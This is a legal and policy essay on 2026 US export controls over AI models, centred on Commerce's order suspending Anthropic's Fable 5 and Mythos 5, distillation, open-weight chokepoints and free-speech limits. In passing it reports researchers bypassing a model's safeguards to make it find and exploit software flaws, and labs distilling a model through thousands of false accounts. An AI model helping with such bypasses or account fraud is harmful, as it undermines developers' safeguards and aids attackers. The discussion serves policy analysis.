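On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. It invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and to agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had 60 days to design classified tests to decide which models the scheme covers.

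A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted partners. In a letter Anthropic received on the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

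Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not say how they might use the models. The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws.

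Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

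Anthropic then repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an exploit for one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. One was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that an American licence requirement could not have withdrawn. If these tests are right, the method added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But the tests cover only the tasks in the report, and an official could reasonably have worried that the method would work on harder ones. Commerce has not published any tests of its own. Anthropic says the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

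On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models.

| From | Customers with Mythos 5 | Customers with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A few vetted partners | Everyone |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | Approved American organisations | None |
| 1 July | Approved American organisations, with more to follow | Everyone |

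In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter blocks legitimate requests for help with ordinary programming more often too, so the public model is slightly less useful to defenders than it was before the dispute.

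Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. On 26 June he had also kept the power to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, at the government's request. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's procedure. The voluntary scheme therefore works partly because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

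### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The EAR also let BIS privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get them. Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

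Neither power fits the June letter well. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that the statute requires for emerging technology. Kessler later testified that other departments had not conducted a review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, while Lutnick's requirement was worldwide and covered even a Canadian programmer. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gave the concern some factual basis but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

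The bigger novelty was the claim that a company exports a model when a foreigner uses it. A user in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software on an American server is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Those opinions were still on its website at the end of June. They are also why a university can run its agent for a foreign partner without a licence, as long as the agent stays on the university's server.

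Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether giving access to foreigners inside the United States is an export. It is one only if the company releases "technology" or source code to them. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

Commerce's best answer is that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without ever seeing the weights, by asking it enough questions and training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer a finished program's source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is a good one, though distillation may now be much easier than reverse engineering.

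Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory, under which a model's answer counts as technology if someone needs it to make a controlled item. This would suit hacking quite well, because an answer that explains to a foreign user how to write spyware that antivirus programs miss could be an export of unpublished technology under entry 4E001.c. But such a rule would apply only to particular answers, and an AI company could comply by blocking them. Lutnick's letter applied to the whole model, including ordinary uses such as help with spreadsheets.

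### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, which makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the requirement (The Next Web, 2026). It had lost Fable 5 in the general shutdown, and because it employs developers in Canada, the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners. Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its authority under both the export control statute and the law on emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also says no existing classification covers access to models in the cloud. The export control statute shields most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, which is probably why Legion challenges the government's authority and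 not just its judgment.

No reported ruling has followed. The government can argue that the case became moot once Legion got its access back. Legion can reply that a defendant usually cannot end a lawsuit by stopping conduct it remains free to repeat, and Lutnick kept that freedom.

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled items. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supports the bill because Chinese companies can rent time on chips they are barred from buying. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as still with the Senate's banking committee. Mayer Brown and others take the bill as a sign that Commerce does not yet have this power.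 That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

If BIS used the bill to control remote access to the software in 4D004, a laboratory could also need a licence even to run its agent on a foreign partner's test network. That would remove the safest way of sharing an agent with foreign researchers and add to the existing incentive to publish it instead.

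On 19 November BIS brought in a rule that requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing remotely to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is about the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licence applies to the chips, so BIS did not have to claim that computing over the internet is itself an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position without overturning it. The law on hosted models like Fable 5 is therefore about as unclear as it was in June.

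### Where controls can still reach open models

The only export-control entry the United States has written for AI model weights did not cover published weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry.

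Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The writers who argued about Chinese models in the summer of 2026 disagreed mainly about which points those are. The main candidates are these:

| Point of control | Who has to act | What a rule there can stop | What gets past it |
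|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chipmakers and data centres | Some training and running of large models | Smuggled chips, and models already published |
| Hosted access | AI companies | Distillation and misuse through accounts the company can identify | False accounts, and anyone using an open model |
| Platforms and clouds | Companies such as GitHub, Hugging Face and Amazon | Easy downloads, and use on American servers | Copies on foreign sites and private computers |
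| Transfers before publication | The developer | Private sharing with chosen foreigners | Publication itself |

The argument began on 16 July, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which even sceptics rated about level with the best public models of early 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Fable on an industrial scale and used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out. The government has not published its evidence, but if the accusation is right, a competitor can copy valuable abilities from a hosted model very quickly.

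Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that the government accused Moonshot of opening false accounts and using restricted chips, and that neither offence depends on open weights. An Entity List designation would limit what Moonshot can buy from American companies, but it would not stop an American from downloading K3. Stout would make AI companies responsible for policing their own accounts, because they can see payments and patterns of use long before a regulator can.

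This is sensible, but the companies have found it difficult. Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also produce. Each account may look normal, so a company has to notice that thousands of them belong together.

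MacCarthy would instead restrict models through the platforms that distribute and run them. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he opposes a general ban on open models but objects that the government's voluntary reviews apparently leave them out. He proposes mandatory reviews for open and closed models alike, and a ban on any that fail. Critics object that criminals would download a banned model anyway. He replies that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud, and that American law can reach both. He argues that a ban would push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards. He concedes that it would not reach developers, servers and users abroad, and recommends cooperation with China to deal with them.

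MacCarthy is right that a ban can reduce use without ending it. But a ban works best against people who want convenience and have something to lose, such as businesses. Someone who already buys stolen passwords would find it only slightly inconvenient to download the model from an underground source. A ban would therefore take the model away from more defenders than attackers, unless the attackers were mostly beginners.

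### The case that controls backfire

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the June letter drove customers towards Chinese models. The day after the letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. A Japanese laboratory soon offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic among the top models in 2026.

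The timing weakens this evidence. Z.ai must have started building GLM-5.2 before the letter, and the growth on OpenRouter began more than a year before it. The letter certainly helped rivals market their models. Showing that it also led customers to switch would require comparing the rate of switching before and after 12 June, and separating foreign customers from American ones.

Stout has better evidence on how companies respond to controls in general. A study of the "China Rule", a 2007 American export rule, found that imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, while the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Controls of this kind gain time, and the benefit depends on how that time is used. A hardware control slows a rival while it builds a substitute, but with open weights a substitute is often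 already available, so a control may gain no time.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that a licence requirement for open models would in practice forbid them, because a developer cannot publish a model openly and also check every user's nationality. The requirement would also do nothing about misuse by Americans. The article discusses a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would have banned trade in all AI models with China, including open ones, and recommends assessing each model instead. Models that could help somebody design a biological weapon, for instance, might go only to vetted researchers.

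### What free speech protects

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, could also limit American controls on published code. The best-known case concerns encryption, which the United States used to regulate as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. Officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, and he sued in 1995.

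In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that source code can be speech because programmers use it to explain their ideas to one another. Requiring a licence to publish it is then a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, but the encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

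*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code that people can read, and gave no view on compiled programs.

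In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third accepted this but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did when a computer ran it rather than the information it conveyed to a reader. *Corley* is probably the government's best precedent for a rule on offensive agents, since such a rule would also target what the code does. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may require a licence to publish source code.

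The EAR covers gun-making files even after they are published, but whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech is unsettled. The company Defense Distributed challenged an earlier export restriction on such files. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend that restriction without deciding whether it violated free speech, and the government settled the case in 2018.

Different parts of an offensive agent would probably get different protection. The source code of an agentic framework is readable, and other researchers learn from it, so it resembles Bernstein's program. A trained policy is a file of numbers that nobody reads for its ideas. Its author could argue that publishing it lets others check a scientific result, but a court might well find this argument too indirect. A paper describing either one has the strongest protection.

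The rule's chances in court would also depend on its form. A requirement to get a licence before posting any framework would raise every problem the *Bernstein* panel identified, including the limits on court review that remain in the export control statute. A power to order the removal of a particular framework, after officials had shown a judge that attackers were using it, would be much more likely to survive, but it would come too late to stop the first attacks.

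The statute behind emergency economic sanctions exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects a ban on a free model file to face the same obstacle. Congress could repeal the exemption, but the First Amendment would still apply.

### What an American rule could have done about ARTEX

A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, and a Chinese company later bought CyberStrikeAI. None of the American measures of 2026 would have prevented either framework's release. When somebody in China uploads a program to an American website, the program enters the United States, but export rules apply to what leaves. Any export rule would therefore have had to apply to GitHub, an American company that sends copies abroad.

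Suppose the EAR had no exclusion for published agentic frameworks, and GitHub had to remove any that officials identified. If GitHub had removed every copy of ARTEX on 30 October, the day of Google's warning, 25 days would have remained in Intezer's count of consoles. At 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week, about 3,200 to 4,600 appeared in those 25 days. The removal could have prevented at most that many by then, and the true figure would be much lower. Many people already had the code, and about 80% of the consoles were in Chinese, so their users could probably have found it on Chinese sites. If the removal had stopped only the English-language consoles, it would have prevented about 600 to 900.

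Officials would have achieved more by acting in August, when fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week. But they would then have had to pick the tool out from the many other testing tools on GitHub, and a rule broad enough to catch it on the first day would also have caught many legitimate projects.

Controls on American hosted models would have changed little, because cheap DeepSeek models performed most of the tasks. Controls on chips might make the next Chinese model more expensive to train, but they cannot withdraw one that people have already downloaded. Putting CyberStrikeAI's owner on the Entity List would have restricted the owner's purchases from America, but people could still have downloaded CyberStrikeAI for free.

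China's government had the most power over ARTEX's author. Chinese regulations from 2021 forbid publishing tools made specifically to exploit software flaws for harmful ends. ARTEX's author says the tool was for research and authorised testing, the same defence an American author would offer. So even if China and the United States cooperated fully, someone would still have to decide whether a general testing tool counts as an attack tool.

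The mismatch is greater for training environments. NetSecGame comes from Prague, CybORG from Australia and NASimJax from Belgium. If the United States had required a licence to publish such environments, Microsoft would have needed one for CyberBattleSim, but the other three could still have been published, and Americans could have downloaded them freely. The Wassenaar lists exempt software in the public domain, so a common rule would need all 42 members to agree. An American rule alone would mostly move the research elsewhere.

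### Rulings and records that would settle the matter

BIS could issue an advisory opinion, without waiting for a court, on whether a foreigner's use of a model hosted on an American server is an export and whether the opinions of 2009 to 2014 still apply. If BIS claims the power again, a court would test that claim in Legion's case or a later one. The Remote Access Security Act would make most of the dispute irrelevant.

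Testing could show whether the June letter protected anybody. The House members asked Commerce whether the hacking ability that worried the department was unique to Anthropic's models or also present in others that stayed on the market, including open-weight ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could find out by giving the same hacking tasks to Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed, the best rival hosted model and the best open-weight model. Suppose they solved 60, 55 and 50 of 100 tasks, respectively. Withdrawing Fable 5 would then have reduced the number of tasks an attacker could complete by at most ten, or by five if the attacker could also bypass the rival's safeguards. If the open-weight model had solved only 10, the government would have had a much stronger reason to act, though still not necessarily against users in Canada.

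For published code, the most useful fact is where attackers get their copies. GitHub could report how many downloads of ARTEX and its forks came from each country and when. Investigators could compare those dates with the first appearance of consoles, and report how many consoles ran on servers rented from American companies. If most attackers relied on American platforms or clouds, MacCarthy's chokepoint is real and a removal power could be worthwhile. If most used Chinese sites and servers, the United States could give up some of its own researchers' freedom to publish for very little benefit.

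Courts won't settle the free-speech question until the government restricts a framework or trained policy and its author sues. BIS could at least learn how such a case would go by publishing a draft rule for comment, as it did with intrusion software in 2015.
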